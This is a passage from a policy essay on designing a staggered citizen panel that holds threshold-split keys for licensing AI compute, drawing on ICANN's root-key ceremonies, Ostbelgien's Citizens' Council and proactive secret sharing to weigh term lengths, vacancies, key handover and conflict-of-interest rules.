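For an unusual request that a written standard covers, drawing jurors for each case is probably the best choice, provided they are well prepared. In the model, a juror who serves on a single case has a risk of *m*, a newcomer's chance of being misled. The best standing member has a risk of about 16%, so drawing jurors for each case is safer only if training and a narrow question bring *m* below that level.

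Before they commit to a term length, rule-writers could run rehearsals with a misleading expert and count how many trained citizens approve the dangerous requests. If a third of them do, the panel isn't ready for case-by-case draws. The test would be somewhat too easy, because a real developer would have more time and money to prepare its argument than the people writing the exercise.

Some requests won't fit any standard written in advance, such as one for a new kind of AI system that the regulations don't cover. Bagg's warning applies fully to these requests. For the members who handle them, it seems reasonable to set a term of two or three years without renewal, provide their own researchers, and regularly change which developers they deal with. A term much longer than three years would make sense only if tests showed that members were still getting noticeably better at the work.

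Standing members also help in emergencies. The surveillance court must have at least three judges living in the Washington area, so that someone can hear an urgent application. If a model in use began to behave dangerously, members already trained and living nearby could meet that afternoon to decide whether to withhold the next renewal, while a jury might take days to assemble.

A legislature will have to guess how long the first terms should be. It could require a review after several years, using the results of the rehearsals and any record of attempted bribes, and then lengthen or shorten the terms. Any change should apply only to people who haven't yet taken their seats, so that no keyholder can gain by lobbying for a longer term.

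## Staggering the terms and filling empty seats

If nine keyholders all started three-year terms on the same day, nine beginners would replace them at once. If three seats changed hands every year instead, at least six members would normally have a year or more of experience. That would make the panel much harder to mislead, unless the same false story convinces everyone. Some members will leave early under either arrangement, and a 6-of-9 panel can't approve anything once four seats are empty.

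### Spreading out the newcomers

The model used earlier to compare term lengths assumed that an expert could mislead 30% of newcomers and 5% of experienced members. On a 6-of-9 panel, a dangerous request gets through if at least six members believe the expert. There are 84 ways to choose six members out of nine, 36 ways to choose seven and nine ways to choose eight. If members err independently, nine newcomers will approve the request with probability

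84 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7³ + 36 × 0.3⁷ × 0.7² + 9 × 0.3⁸ × 0.7 + 0.3⁹ ≈ 0.025,

or about 2.5%.

A panel with three newcomers and six experienced members will approve it about 0.008% of the time. The expert has a 2.7% chance of misleading all three newcomers, but must also mislead at least three of the other six, which has a 0.22% chance. Multiplying the two gives 0.006%. The remainder comes from cases in which the expert misleads fewer newcomers but more experienced members.

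| Newcomers among the nine | Chance of approving a dangerous request |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 870,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 380 |
| 9 | 1 in 40 |

This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of staggering, because a panel that changes all at once is inexperienced only at the start of each term. If learning takes six months and terms last three years, both kinds of panel average one and a half newcomers over time, but only the staggered panel spreads out their arrivals. Averaged over the three years, the panel that changes all at once approves about one dangerous request in 240, and the staggered panel about one in 25,000. A developer that can choose when to apply will wait until the panel is weakest, which widens the gap.

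Staggering also limits the damage from a rigged draw like those in Medici Florence. Someone who rigged a single draw for a compute panel would gain all nine seats if everyone left together, but only three if a third left each year. Three members can neither permit a run nor block one, so that person would have to rig the draw two years in a row to do either.

### When members make the same mistake

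Those tiny probabilities depend on members erring independently. Suppose one dangerous request in a hundred comes with a story that misleads every member, and the panel judges the other 99 as before. A panel of nine newcomers would then approve 3.5% of dangerous requests, and the panel with three newcomers would approve 1.0%. Staggering would still cut the risk, but by a factor of three and a half instead of more than 300.

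Almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared story, so replacing one member every four months instead of three every year would lower the 1.0% by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. It would also mean running three induction courses a year, each for one person with no other newcomers to discuss it with. It seems better to bring in three people together and spend the effort on a second team of researchers who don't rely on the first team's sources.

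Experienced members can cause shared mistakes too. A newcomer who isn't sure what a normal request looks like may vote with whoever explained the job. If all three newcomers copy the same experienced colleague, an expert who misleads that colleague gets four votes and needs only two more from the other five members. The chance of a wrong approval rises to about 0.11%, roughly 15 times what it was when the newcomers decided for themselves, even though each newcomer is now less likely to be wrong.

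The panel could reduce this by having all members write down a provisional vote and their reasons before they discuss a request. It could also change its chair often, so that no veteran runs the meetings for years.

### The people who guard the internet's root key

The closest working example of staggered keyholders comes from the Domain Name System, which computers use to turn a website's name into a numerical address. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged that address. The chain of signatures leads back to a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps this key in two secure buildings in the United States.

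Twenty-one volunteers help guard it. According to ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014), each building has seven "crypto officers", and another seven people hold what they would need to recover a backup of the key. Staff use the key at four ceremonies a year, two in each building. At least three of that building's officers must attend each ceremony, which takes about four hours. Everyone follows a written script in front of cameras and outside auditors.

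These volunteers give access to the key, watch the staff carry out the script and tell the public whether it went properly. Unlike citizen keyholders, they don't judge whether a request is wise. Most are also specialists. *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, published by IANA, the part of ICANN that looks after the key, calls for people who understand the address system and don't work for the organisations that manage its root. The volunteers' long service is evidence about guarding a key, but it is little evidence of how a nurse or a shopkeeper would judge an AI developer's request.

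The original 2010 plan set no term for the volunteers. By January 2014, after 14 ceremonies, only one of the 21 had resigned, and ICANN asked the public whether to introduce term limits or another form of rotation. About half of the archived replies (ICANN, 2014) came from serving officers, who were commenting on their own jobs.

ICANN At-Large's *At-Large Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing* (2014), a statement on behalf of ordinary internet users, simply recorded two opposing views on term limits. Some users thought indefinite terms were fine because 21 people were enough for any emergency. Others wanted limits and said that a network with 2.6 billion users ought to have plenty of suitable candidates. The statement added that anyone serving indefinitely should keep disclosing conflicts of interest, to reduce the risk of "capture".

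Martin Levy, who had observed a ceremony, called renewal vital in *A response to: Trusted Community Representation for Root KSK* (2014) and recommended staggering it, because volunteers marry, have children, change jobs and get bored. Two serving officers were also open to renewal. Kolkman (2014), in *Comment to TCR DNSSEC Keysigning*, wanted a transparent process that could favour relevant specialists. Moonesamy (2014), in *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies*, thought the idea worth considering but warned that ICANN might act against an officer whose honest assessment it disliked.

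Moonesamy's warning applies to any panel that oversees a powerful organisation. If that organisation decides when each member leaves, it can use rotation to remove its critics.

The current rules deal with much of this problem by fixing the order of departure. IANA can retire officers who have served more than five years, starting with the longest-serving. If two have served equally long, the one who has attended fewer ceremonies goes first. IANA retires at most one officer per scheduled ceremony, and if an officer resigns, replacing them takes the place of a retirement. With 14 officers and four ceremonies a year, replacing everyone this way would take at least three and a half years.

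### Twelve to fifteen years in office

According to the dates of service in IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, four of the 14 officers who started in 2010 had left by 2015, nine served between 12 and 15 years, and one is still in office.

No officer changed between 2017 and 2021. Then 11 of the 14 seats changed hands, with four new officers in 2022, three in 2023, one in 2024 and three in 2025. Many officers were ready to leave at the same time because nearly all of them had started together. In *Root Zone DNSSEC Update*, a September 2022 presentation, Davies reported that many volunteers who had served since 2010 wanted to move on. The pandemic had interrupted normal ceremonies, and ICANN planned to replace the volunteers in stages so that it wouldn't lose their knowledge all at once.

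Some volunteers stepped down out of a sense of fairness. In *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root*, Martinez Cagnazzo (2025) describes leaving to make room for other candidates after noticing that only three of the original volunteers remained.

The three longest-serving officers joined in 2010, 2014 and 2015, so all passed the five-year mark long ago. The rule makes officers eligible for retirement but doesn't require them to leave, and IANA decides the exact schedule. This may do little harm when the work is unpaid and takes one or two trips a year. In a compute law, the same wording could let a three-year term run to fifteen years without anyone breaking a rule, so the law should give each member a leaving date.

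The seven volunteers who hold the means of recovering the backup have no term limit, and three of them have served since 2010. They don't attend regular ceremonies, but IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* requires them to prove every year that they still have their cards. Their long service is easier to defend because they make no regular decisions that an outsider would pay to influence. A compute panel might also let the holders of an emergency backup serve longer than the people who approve requests.

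### Citizens who leave a third at a time

Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, has staggered the terms of ordinary citizens. In 2019 its parliament created a permanent Citizens' Council of 24 people, who choose topics for temporary citizens' assemblies and track what politicians do with the recommendations. Under the original decree, members served for 18 months, and a third left every six months.

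The region had to stagger the first group's terms. Each of the six parties in parliament named one member, six came from an earlier citizens' panel, and the other twelve were chosen by lot. Eight people were to leave after each of the first three assemblies. The party nominees left first, so the group soon had no members chosen by politicians.

A compute panel could first draw lots to give three members one-year terms, three members two-year terms and three members the full three years, much as Argentina did with its legislators. All nine members would still be new in the opening months, so the first panel should spend that time on rehearsals and routine renewals, and leave unusual requests until later.

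Only former members of a citizens' assembly can enter the draw for the Ostbelgien Council. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) explains that this restriction ensures new members have experience of the process. A compute panel could similarly require people to have handled routine renewals before they can be chosen to judge unusual requests. This would shorten the learning period, but would also give developers a short list of likely future members to study.

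Earlier service may not give everyone enough confidence to speak up. Velghe, Bottin and colleagues (2025), who have followed the Ostbelgien project since it began, found in their review, *The Ostbelgien Model*, that one experience isn't always enough for people unused to politics or public speaking. Those people would be the most likely to defer to a confident veteran.

The timetable also slipped. Velghe and colleagues report that healthy turnover among members took time to achieve, partly because the pandemic made attendance harder. The region had intended to hold up to three assemblies a year, but following up their recommendations was too much work, and it now plans about one. A third of the Council leaves after each assembly, so with one assembly a year, each member would serve about three years, double the original term. Pesch, a reporter for the broadcaster BRF, notes that parliament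 amended the decree after five years to match the length of Council terms to the assemblies.

Nobody in Ostbelgien seems to have stretched the terms on purpose. But ending a keyholder's term on a calendar date is safer than ending it after a set number of requests, because a developer might well delay its requests to keep a friendly member in place.

Ostbelgien provides limited evidence about citizens with real power, because its assemblies can only advise. A developer has far more to gain from a keyholder's signature than from the choice of topic for an advisory assembly. *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (El Herfi, Kies and Paulis, 2025) compared eight European schemes and found Ostbelgien's the most firmly built into law and politics. Aachen, Brussels, Lüneburg and Paris have adopted modified versions, according to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*.

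### How long a captured group lasts

Staggering can make it slower to remove every member a company has captured. If the whole panel leaves together every three years, all captured members will be gone after 18 months on average. If three members leave each year, a captured member from the newest group will stay for another two to three years.

The company will usually lose its power to get improper approvals much sooner. Suppose it has captured exactly six of the nine members. It will no longer have enough votes once an honest person replaces one of them. With yearly rotation, this will happen within a year unless the three honest members are the next to leave. If the six captured members are a random selection, the chance of that is 1 in 84. Even a company that has captured all nine would fall below six votes at the second rotation, less than two years away.

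The power to block lasts longer because blocking takes only four members. After the first rotation, a company that began with six would still have at least four about 75% of the time.

These estimates assume that the replacements stay honest. Veterans captured by the company might train the newcomers, introduce them to its lobbyists and vouch for its engineers. Replacing all the members at once would prevent this, which is the best argument for doing so. A staggered panel can reduce the risk by having independent staff train newcomers and by letting a court remove members early if it finds them corrupt.

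### What an empty seat does to the vote

On a 6-of-9 panel, each empty seat means one fewer member is needed to block a request. The table also shows how often the panel would fail to assemble six people if each serving member independently missed one meeting in ten.

| Empty seats | Members needed to permit | Members needed to block | Meetings with too few members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.8% |
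| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4% |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 15% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 47% |
| 4 | 6 | None | 100% |

With weekly renewals, a full panel would fall short about once every two years, and a panel with two empty seats about eight times a year. The panel could usually meet again the next day, but that would be too late for a chip whose authorisation ran out that night.

Root key ceremonies need three officers, but IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* explains that the organisers call more in case of problems such as delayed flights. Volunteers once had to find their own travel funds, and Moonesamy missed the February 2012 ceremony for lack of them. IANA now offers to pay for travel. Citizen keyholders would need pay and expenses that let them attend without help from an employer or a sponsor.

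Attendance also matters for discovering theft. Kolkman worked out that if any *M* of *N* officers can use a key, at least *N* − *M* + 1 of them have to check their own credentials to be sure that nobody has secretly used it. For the root key, which needs three officers out of seven, that means five. On a 6-of-9 compute panel, four members would have to check, because a thief could then have at most the other five tokens, one fewer than the key requires. If the same people stay away from every meeting, their tokens might go unchecked for a year.

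Lowering a compute panel's voting threshold whenever seats are empty would help anyone seeking an improper approval. If a two-thirds rule applied to the members in office, three vacancies would cut the number of votes needed from six to four. A developer with four captured members would then benefit from driving out three honest ones. Many committees nonetheless use a falling threshold. The original Ostbelgien decree let the Council take ordinary decisions with 13 of its 24 members present and, if they couldn't reach consensus, by two-thirds of those present, so nine people could decide.

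The threshold may also be built into the cryptography, so that five key shares are useless no matter how many seats are empty. Lawmakers could then change the legal rule and still have no way to issue a licence.

### Who gains if nobody appoints a successor

If the chips stop without fresh signatures, an official who wants to shut down AI computing can do it by refusing to fill four seats. If the law instead lets computing continue whenever the panel can't vote, a developer has a reason to help keep the seats empty. Lawmakers can't remove both temptations through the choice of default alone.

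As a compromise, fewer than six members could extend existing permissions while the panel had vacancies, as Aarne and Petrie suggest for the rules of an international system. New training runs would still need six signatures. A company with nothing new to request would then have little reason to prolong the vacancies, and an official couldn't use them to shut down every existing service. The extensions would need a time limit, or a company content with its current permission could rely on them for years.

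Letting members stay on until they are replaced is simpler. Root key officers who resign have to continue until IANA finds a replacement and inducts that person at a ceremony. This seems to work well for them because the job is unpaid, suitable replacements are already waiting, and almost nobody gains from a delay.

A compute keyholder would have more reason to stay, especially if the post paid well. The developer might want to keep a friendly member, or a government might prefer the present panel to the one it expects next. Any of them could delay a successor's background check or challenge the successor in court. A member might also refuse to leave, as the archon Damasias did in Athens.

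Short delays do little harm. If every successor arrived three months late, a three-year term would last three years and three months, and a one-year term would last 15 months. Delays without an end date are dangerous. A sensible rule might let a member stay past the end of a term once, for up to 60 days, to sign routine renewals but not to judge unusual requests. The seat would then become vacant even if no successor was ready.

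The deadline would turn indefinite tenure back into a vacancy, so it would work only if somebody could take over at once.

### Replacements who are already waiting

Root key officers can hand over to people from a standing reserve. IANA lists 12 backup volunteers for 21 active places. Each has passed a background check, and IANA asks them every year to confirm that they are still available. They have to keep their travel documents valid because an emergency ceremony could take place 48 to 72 hours after it is announced.

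A compute panel would need fewer reserves. Suppose each of the nine members had a 15% chance of leaving early in any year, through illness, resignation or dismissal. Three reserves would be enough in about 97% of years and four in more than 99%. A scandal or an epidemic could remove several members at once, so a cautious legislature might train six.

A disadvantage of reserves is that outsiders can start building a relationship with them before they have any power. IANA lets its backups wait indefinitely, and one was on the list from 2010 to 2018 without ever taking an active role. For a compute panel, time in reserve should count towards the maximum length of service, and the reserve should change every year. Reserves would also have to take part in rehearsals, or they would be untrained when they joined the panel.

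The order in which replacements take over matters as much as their number. At IANA, staff choose from the pool, considering geographical and professional diversity. If staff could choose who succeeds a keyholder of AI compute, a developer would have reason to lobby them. It would be safer to set the order by public lottery and have the next person take over automatically. Keeping the order sealed until a keyholder leaves would make it harder for a developer to know whom to approach.

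A lottery held only after a vacancy would avoid the waiting period. Ostbelgien draws lots to replace a Council member who withdraws, but only among people who have already served in an assembly. Drawing from the general public takes longer, because sometimes more than nine in ten people refuse an invitation to a citizens' assembly. If one person in 20 accepted, officials would have to write to about 60 people for a 95% chance of filling a single seat. Vetting and training would then add weeks or months.

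Using both methods therefore makes sense. Reserves can fill unexpected vacancies, while the regular draw takes place about six months before each leaving date so that newcomers finish their training before they start. The law should set the date of the draw, and any citizen should be able to ask a court to order the draw if officials fail to hold it.

A replacement should normally serve only the rest of the departing member's term. If every replacement began a fresh three-year term, the leaving dates would drift, and after a few resignations most of the panel might again leave in the same year. But someone who took over with two months left would have to leave while still learning the job. When less than six months remain, the law could let the replacement finish that term and serve the next one, with a single leaving date set at the start.

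## Passing the key to a new holder

A trained replacement can't approve anything without a share of the key. The departing member could hand over theirs, but may have kept a copy. If successors inherit their predecessors' shares, every rotation adds to the number of people who might hold a working share. On a 6-of-9 panel that replaces three members a year, six people will have left after two years, enough to use the key without the panel if they all kept copies.

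### How to split a key

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three members should be able to use it. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3*x*. The first member's share is the height of the line at *x* = 1, which is 10. The second member gets 13 and the third gets 16. Any two members can work out the slope and trace the line back to *x* = 0, where its height is the key, 7. One member alone can't work out the key, because a line through a single point can have any height at *x* = 0.

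This method is Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A threshold of six requires a curve with five random coefficients instead of a line with one, because it takes six points to determine that curve. Real systems also replace each number with its remainder after division by a huge prime, so that five shares reveal nothing about the key.

Members can use the key without putting it back together. Each member's token can compute part of a signature from its own share, and six parts combine into a signature that a chip will accept. This way, no machine holds the whole key while the panel is working.

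Someone could still steal the key when it is made. If one computer chooses the key and hands out the shares, whoever runs it can keep a copy. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) avoids this by having every holder contribute a random curve. The key is the sum of the curves' starting points, which nobody ever adds up. The system handles private database lookups, but a compute panel could create its key the same way.

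### What departing members take with them

The panel has nine seats, labelled A1 to A3, B1 to B3 and C1 to C3. The A members leave after one year and the B members after two, and all six give their shares to their successors. If each departing member keeps a copy, the six of them hold six different shares and can license any chip that trusts the panel's key, without any serving member's agreement or knowledge.

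Trouble can start after the first year. Three former members with copies need the help of only three serving members, half the usual number.

The risk grows as more people pass through the panel. Suppose everyone who ever holds a share has a 10% chance of leaking it to the same buyer. With the first nine members, the buyer has about one chance in 16,000 of getting six different shares. After ten yearly rotations, 39 people have held a share, and the chance is about one in 15. Shorter terms are meant to make capture harder, but they would make this chance rise faster.

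### Changing the shares while keeping the key

*How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) addresses this problem for computers. It describes a virus that moves between computers and may eventually infect all of them, though only a fraction at any one time. Its solution is for the computers to keep changing their shares, which makes the ones the virus has already collected useless.

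*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) turned the idea into a more practical protocol for secrets that must last for years, such as signing keys. Each holder picks a random curve whose height at *x* = 0 is zero, and privately sends every other holder the curve's height at the recipient's position. All the holders add the heights they receive to their own shares. The combined curve changes everywhere except at *x* = 0, where the key is.

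In the small example, suppose the three members pick slopes of 1, 5 and −2, which add up to 4:

| Member | Old share | Change | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 28 |

The new shares lie on the line 7 + 7*x*, so any two of them still give 7. But someone who combines member 1's old share with member 2's new one gets a line that starts at −1, which is the wrong key.

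Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a key that stays in use for five years. A thief would have all five years to collect enough shares, but only one week if the shares were refreshed weekly. Their scheme also lets members detect a damaged share and rebuild it for its owner without showing it to anyone else, which would help a keyholder whose token breaks.

Adding new holders takes an extra step. Each continuing holder splits their share into pieces and sends one to every member of the new group, according to a report for the blockchain company Obol by a researcher with the username aragirtas. Each new member then combines the pieces into a fresh share of the same key. A 6-of-9 panel needs six of its old members to do this. If three leave, only six remain, so a departing member has to help if one of those six is ill. The handover should therefore happen before the departing members'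 last day.

The threshold can change at the same time. A panel could go from 6 of 9 to 7 of 11 without anyone touching the chips.

A handover also gives an attacker two groups to target. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) describes a committee of five in which any three shares reveal the key. An attacker who corrupts two old members and two new ones can end up with three different shares, even though neither committee had three corrupt members. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents a protocol for committees whose membership keeps changing. The protocol temporarily raises the number of shares needed to reveal the key, in this example from three to five.

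Both the 1995 protocol and CHURP assume that fewer than half the holders are corrupt in any period, which on a panel of nine means at most four. In practice, a 6-of-9 panel can lose at most three members, because if four refuse to take part, the remaining five can't complete a refresh. The members who could block an approval could therefore also block the handover, so a law would need a way to remove them.

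### Why old shares have to be erased

Refresh doesn't completely solve the problem of the six former members. The A and B members all served together in the first year, so if all six kept their shares from that year, they could still combine them to recover the same key. Refreshing every week wouldn't help, because the same nine people would hold each week's shares and could save every version.

Refresh does stop people who served at different times from combining the shares they kept. In the earlier example, where each holder has a 10% chance of leaking, refresh at every rotation would keep the buyer's chance of success after ten rotations below about one in 1,400, compared with one in 15 without it. This holds even if the people who leak have saved all their old shares, as long as everyone else has erased theirs.

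Ostrovsky and Yung recognised that protection was impossible unless the machines could erase part of their memory. Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures* that this is true of any ordinary computer. They show that quantum computers could in principle do without erasure, but this doesn't help a panel using tokens available today. They also point out that secure erasure is hard to ensure in practice. A departing member can show an auditor an empty token, but can't prove that no copy of its contents exists.

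The Obol report deals with this by limiting how many holders may leave. It concerns groups of computers that share a signing key on the Ethereum blockchain and assumes that fewer than a third of the computers in a group are dishonest. If the threshold is *t* and up to *f* current holders may be dishonest, at most *t* − *f* − 1 holders from the same period may ever leave. For a 6-of-9 panel with two dishonest members, the limit is three.

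A panel that replaces three members a year would break that limit in its second year, when the fourth of the original nine left. The Obol groups can respond by withdrawing from the blockchain and giving up the key. A compute panel whose key is built into a million chips can't do that, so it needs a more reliable way to make sure departing members don't keep copies.

### Tokens that members hand back

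The simplest approach is never to let members see their shares. A token can create a share internally and sign with it without revealing it. During a refresh, the tokens would exchange encrypted messages that their holders couldn't read, then erase the old shares. A member who leaves hands back the token in front of witnesses, much as the Athenian treasurers handed over the temple ornaments.

The internet's root key has even stronger protection. A serving volunteer explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that the volunteers never handle the cryptographic key, which stays inside tamper-resistant devices that can destroy it if someone tries to open them. A volunteer instead holds an ordinary metal key to an inner box, where IANA keeps the smart cards that operate the devices. A former volunteer who had copied the metal key would still need to get into a guarded building.

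This arrangement gives a lot of power to whoever controls the building. The same volunteer worries that the government could keep the volunteers out, because both sites are in the United States. A government could stop a compute panel from signing in the same way, and if it wanted an improper approval, it would have possession of the devices. Personal tokens spread that risk but are easier to lose or steal.

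If one company made all nine tokens, a single design flaw could also expose every share or make every token fail. If three companies made three tokens each, a flaw in one design would expose only three shares. If it made those three tokens fail, the other six would be just enough to sign and to issue replacements.

| Method | What a former member could still use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the same share | The share, for as long as the key lasts | Copies build up with every departure |
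| Hand back a copy-proof token | Nothing, if the token works as designed | A flaw in the token, or a false return |
| Refresh at every change | The old share, but only with five others from the same period | Old shares must be erased |
| Replace the key | Nothing, once devices stop trusting the old key | Every device has to learn the new one |

A compute panel should combine the second and third methods, because the token makes copying difficult and refresh limits the damage if someone succeeds anyway. Even a thief who learned to open old tokens would need six from the same period.

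### Two replacements in sixteen years

Replacing the key would be the cleanest solution, but it is slow when millions of devices have to recognise the new one. For example, the computers that look up internet addresses, called resolvers, each keep a list of the internet root keys they trust. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains that there is no convenient way to get them all to accept a new one quickly.

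The first key came into use in 2010, and its replacement was due in October 2017. IANA postponed the change because more resolvers than expected seemed not to recognise the new key, and made it a year later. In 2019 it proposed replacing the key every three years, but the next replacement took eight years.

The main causes of the delay were travel and hardware problems, not cryptography. According to a timeline published by NOG.fi, keyholders couldn't travel during the pandemic. Staff generated a new key in 2023 but had to retire it because support for the devices protecting it was ending, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026). They switched suppliers and made another key in 2024. That key first became visible to resolvers in January 2025 and took over 21 months later, on 11 October 2026.

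The change seems to have gone well. Four days later, ICANN said that the change had finished as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain. The old key will remain formally valid until it is revoked, which IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules for January 2027.

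It was hard to know beforehand whether everyone was ready. More than 95% of resolvers that report which keys they trust had the new key after about 500 days. But when APNIC tested from the users' side in April 2026, it could confirm the new key for fewer than 20% of users whose resolvers check signatures. APNIC thought that figure was improbable and found a lot of noise in its method. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of reporting resolvers still trusted the old 2010 key seven years after it was revoked.

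Most of the root key's officers have left since 2022, but their departure didn't require a new key, because none of them had ever held a piece of it.

### Chips that recognise only one key

If the panel works through cloud companies, replacing keys is easy. Each member can have a separate key, and the companies can keep a list of the nine they accept. When a member leaves, the companies delete that member's key from the list, and any copy of it stops working the same day. The list needs as much protection as the keys, because whoever can edit it can choose the panel. Changes to it should require six members' signatures.

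Chips like those in Petrie's design, which have the public key built into their circuits, can't do this. Refresh suits them well because it changes the shares but not the public key. But if the full key ever leaks, the panel can't cancel it, and anyone who has it can license every one of those chips without the panel's permission for as long as the chips work.

Losing the key would be just as permanent. On a 6-of-9 panel, destroying four shares would stop the chips for good, unless members can rebuild the shares first or have a backup. Maram and colleagues cite an estimate that lost keys have made four million bitcoins permanently inaccessible. But a backup brings back the former-holder problem, because refreshing the panel's shares doesn't change a stored copy of the key. The people who guard the backup therefore need their own copy-proof tokens and share refresh.

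Designers could reduce these risks by using a different key for each generation of chips, so that a theft affects only one generation. They could also build in a second public key, whose holders could disable the first in an emergency. The method used for the root key, in which the old key signs the new one, wouldn't be safe after a theft because the thief could also sign a new one. The second key would need its own holders, separate from the panel, and its own rules for replacing them.

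Either way, the cryptography has to stay secure for the life of the chip. APNIC warns that owners of long-lived keys must plan sooner for quantum computers. The root key's managers intend to move to a different signature method between 2027 and 2029. A panel with a fixed key couldn't switch methods later, so it would have to choose a lasting one at the start.

### The day of the handover

The order of events matters. If the old tokens erase their shares before anyone has tested the new ones, a mistake could destroy the key. If they wait too long, both sets of shares are live at once. A safe sequence would be:

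1. An auditor checks each newcomer's identity and registers their token.
2. At least six of the old members run the refresh, which gives all nine members of the new panel new shares.
3. Members 1 to 6 of the new panel sign a harmless test message, and then members 4 to 9 sign another. Together the two tests use every new share.
4. A test chip confirms that both signatures match the existing public key.
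5. The old shares are erased, and the leavers hand in their tokens for destruction.

Each step should happen in front of witnesses, and membership should stay frozen until the last step is finished. Herzberg and colleagues count a holder who is corrupt during a refresh as corrupt in both the period before it and the period after, so a single lapse during a refresh can do damage in both periods. It would also help to review each handover afterwards, as the root key's staff do after every ceremony. Their improvements have included a plastic shield to keep people from seeing the contacts on a memory card. A failed safe lock once delayed them for two days.

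### Preparing the newcomer

Transferring the key securely does little good if the new holder can be persuaded to sign anything. Newcomers seem to make more mistakes in their first months, so they should get that early practice before they receive a share of the key. If officials hold the draw six months before a seat changes hands, they could spend the first three months on background checks and the last three on induction.

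The newcomer would spend the first month taking the basic course and watching the panel work, without a vote. Shadowing probably helps, as it seems to have helped new audit partners at large clients. Like the serving members, the newcomer should write down their own decision on each request before any discussion.

In the second month, the new holder would handle practice requests, some of them false. One might include an inspector's report with an altered figure. In another, the developer might split a large training run into several that each look small. A trusted member of staff might give a wrong explanation, or a caller posing as the panel's secretary might ask for the token. The trainer would explain each trick the same day.

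The newcomer then takes a test, which has to be long enough to fail most unprepared people without failing competent ones. Suppose, as in the earlier model, that an unprepared newcomer falls for 30% of false requests and a competent member for 5%. With five false requests and one mistake allowed, 98% of competent people would pass, but so would 53% of unprepared ones. With twenty false requests and three mistakes allowed, the pass rates would be 98% and 11%. The test also needs plenty of honest requests and a limit on wrongful refusals, or a newcomer could pass by refusing everything.

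A test can be abused, as Florence's scrutiny of candidates was. If staff could fail anyone they found awkward, they would control who joined the panel. The pass mark should be fixed in advance, the marker shouldn't know the candidates' names, and candidates who fail should have a second attempt and a right of appeal. Only those who pass would receive a token, on the day of the handover.

### Finding out whether it works

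The panel could keep mixing false requests into its ordinary work, with safeguards so that signing one by mistake couldn't license a real chip. If members in their first six months caught about as many as members in their third year, the induction would be working. If the newer members caught fewer, the trainers could use the types of request those members missed to decide what to change.

That comparison can't show which part of the induction helped. To test whether, say, the month of observation cuts mistakes from 30% to 15%, researchers would need about 120 people who had observed and 120 who hadn't, if each judged one false request. A panel that takes in three people a year would need 80 years to supply all 240. It would be better to run the experiment with paid volunteers before the first panel sits.

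The protection against former members needs its own test. Every few years, auditors could ask an outside laboratory to try to recover shares from returned tokens before they are destroyed. If the laboratory could open six tokens from the same period, the panel's former members might be able to do so too.

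## Bans on serving again and cooling-off rules

A trained keyholder with a tested token may still hope for another term, own shares in an AI company or expect a job at one. A law needs a separate rule for each: a ban on serving again, a bar on prior ties to AI companies and a cooling-off period before working for one.

### Serving a second time

A ban on returning matters most when officials can choose who returns. It changes very little if a lottery draws members from the whole public. Suppose ten million people would accept a seat and the panel fills three seats a year. A former member's chance of being drawn again over the next 50 years is about one in 67,000, and officials can't raise it. If the lottery instead draws from a pool of 100 trained citizens, a former member who rejoins the pool has about a 26% chance of getting a seat within ten years.

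A compulsory gap between terms does little to weaken an official's influence over a member who wants to serve again. If a second term is worth $100,000 to the member, and the official can raise the chance of getting it from 10% to 60%, the official's goodwill is worth $50,000. A three-year wait, with future money discounted at 5% a year, lowers that only to about $43,000. Florence required gaps between terms, and some men still served many times.

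Members' knowledge of the job, the usual reason for letting them return, goes out of date while they are away. If half of it goes out of date every two years, only about 35% is still useful after three years. A gap long enough to break up old relationships would therefore also make much of a returning member's experience less useful.

IANA, which manages the internet's root key, uses a third arrangement. An officer it retires for long service can apply to join the backup pool and be considered for a future role. This keeps experienced people available in an emergency. But IANA's staff choose replacements from the pool, so an officer who wants to come back has a reason to stay on good terms with them. That matters less for IANA's officers, who are unpaid volunteers, than it would for well-paid keyholders.

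A lifetime ban on holding a second full term seems best for a compute panel. Former members could join an emergency reserve for two years after leaving. A public lottery would set the order in which they are called, and they would sign only routine renewals, for 60 days at most. If a panel draws a few people from a larger pool for each request, the ban should apply to rejoining the pool, because pool members have to serve repeatedly.

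Besides losing experience, a ban on serving again may lead people to behave worse unless they fear prosecution, as the Brazilian audits suggest. But a second term is a poor reward for good behaviour if the official who grants it also wants something from the panel.

### Ties that members bring with them

IANA's rule against keyholders who work for the root's managers covers only ICANN, its affiliate PTI and Verisign. A compute law would need a longer list, covering AI developers, cloud companies, chip makers and the public bodies that use large clusters or oversee the panel.

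A true lottery rarely selects many people with such ties. If 2% of adults had one, the chance that a panel of nine would include at least four of them, enough to block a request, would be about one in 54,000. But if the panel were drawn only from people willing to serve, and those with ties were ten times as likely as others to accept a seat, they would make up 17% of the pool and the chance would rise to about one in 20.

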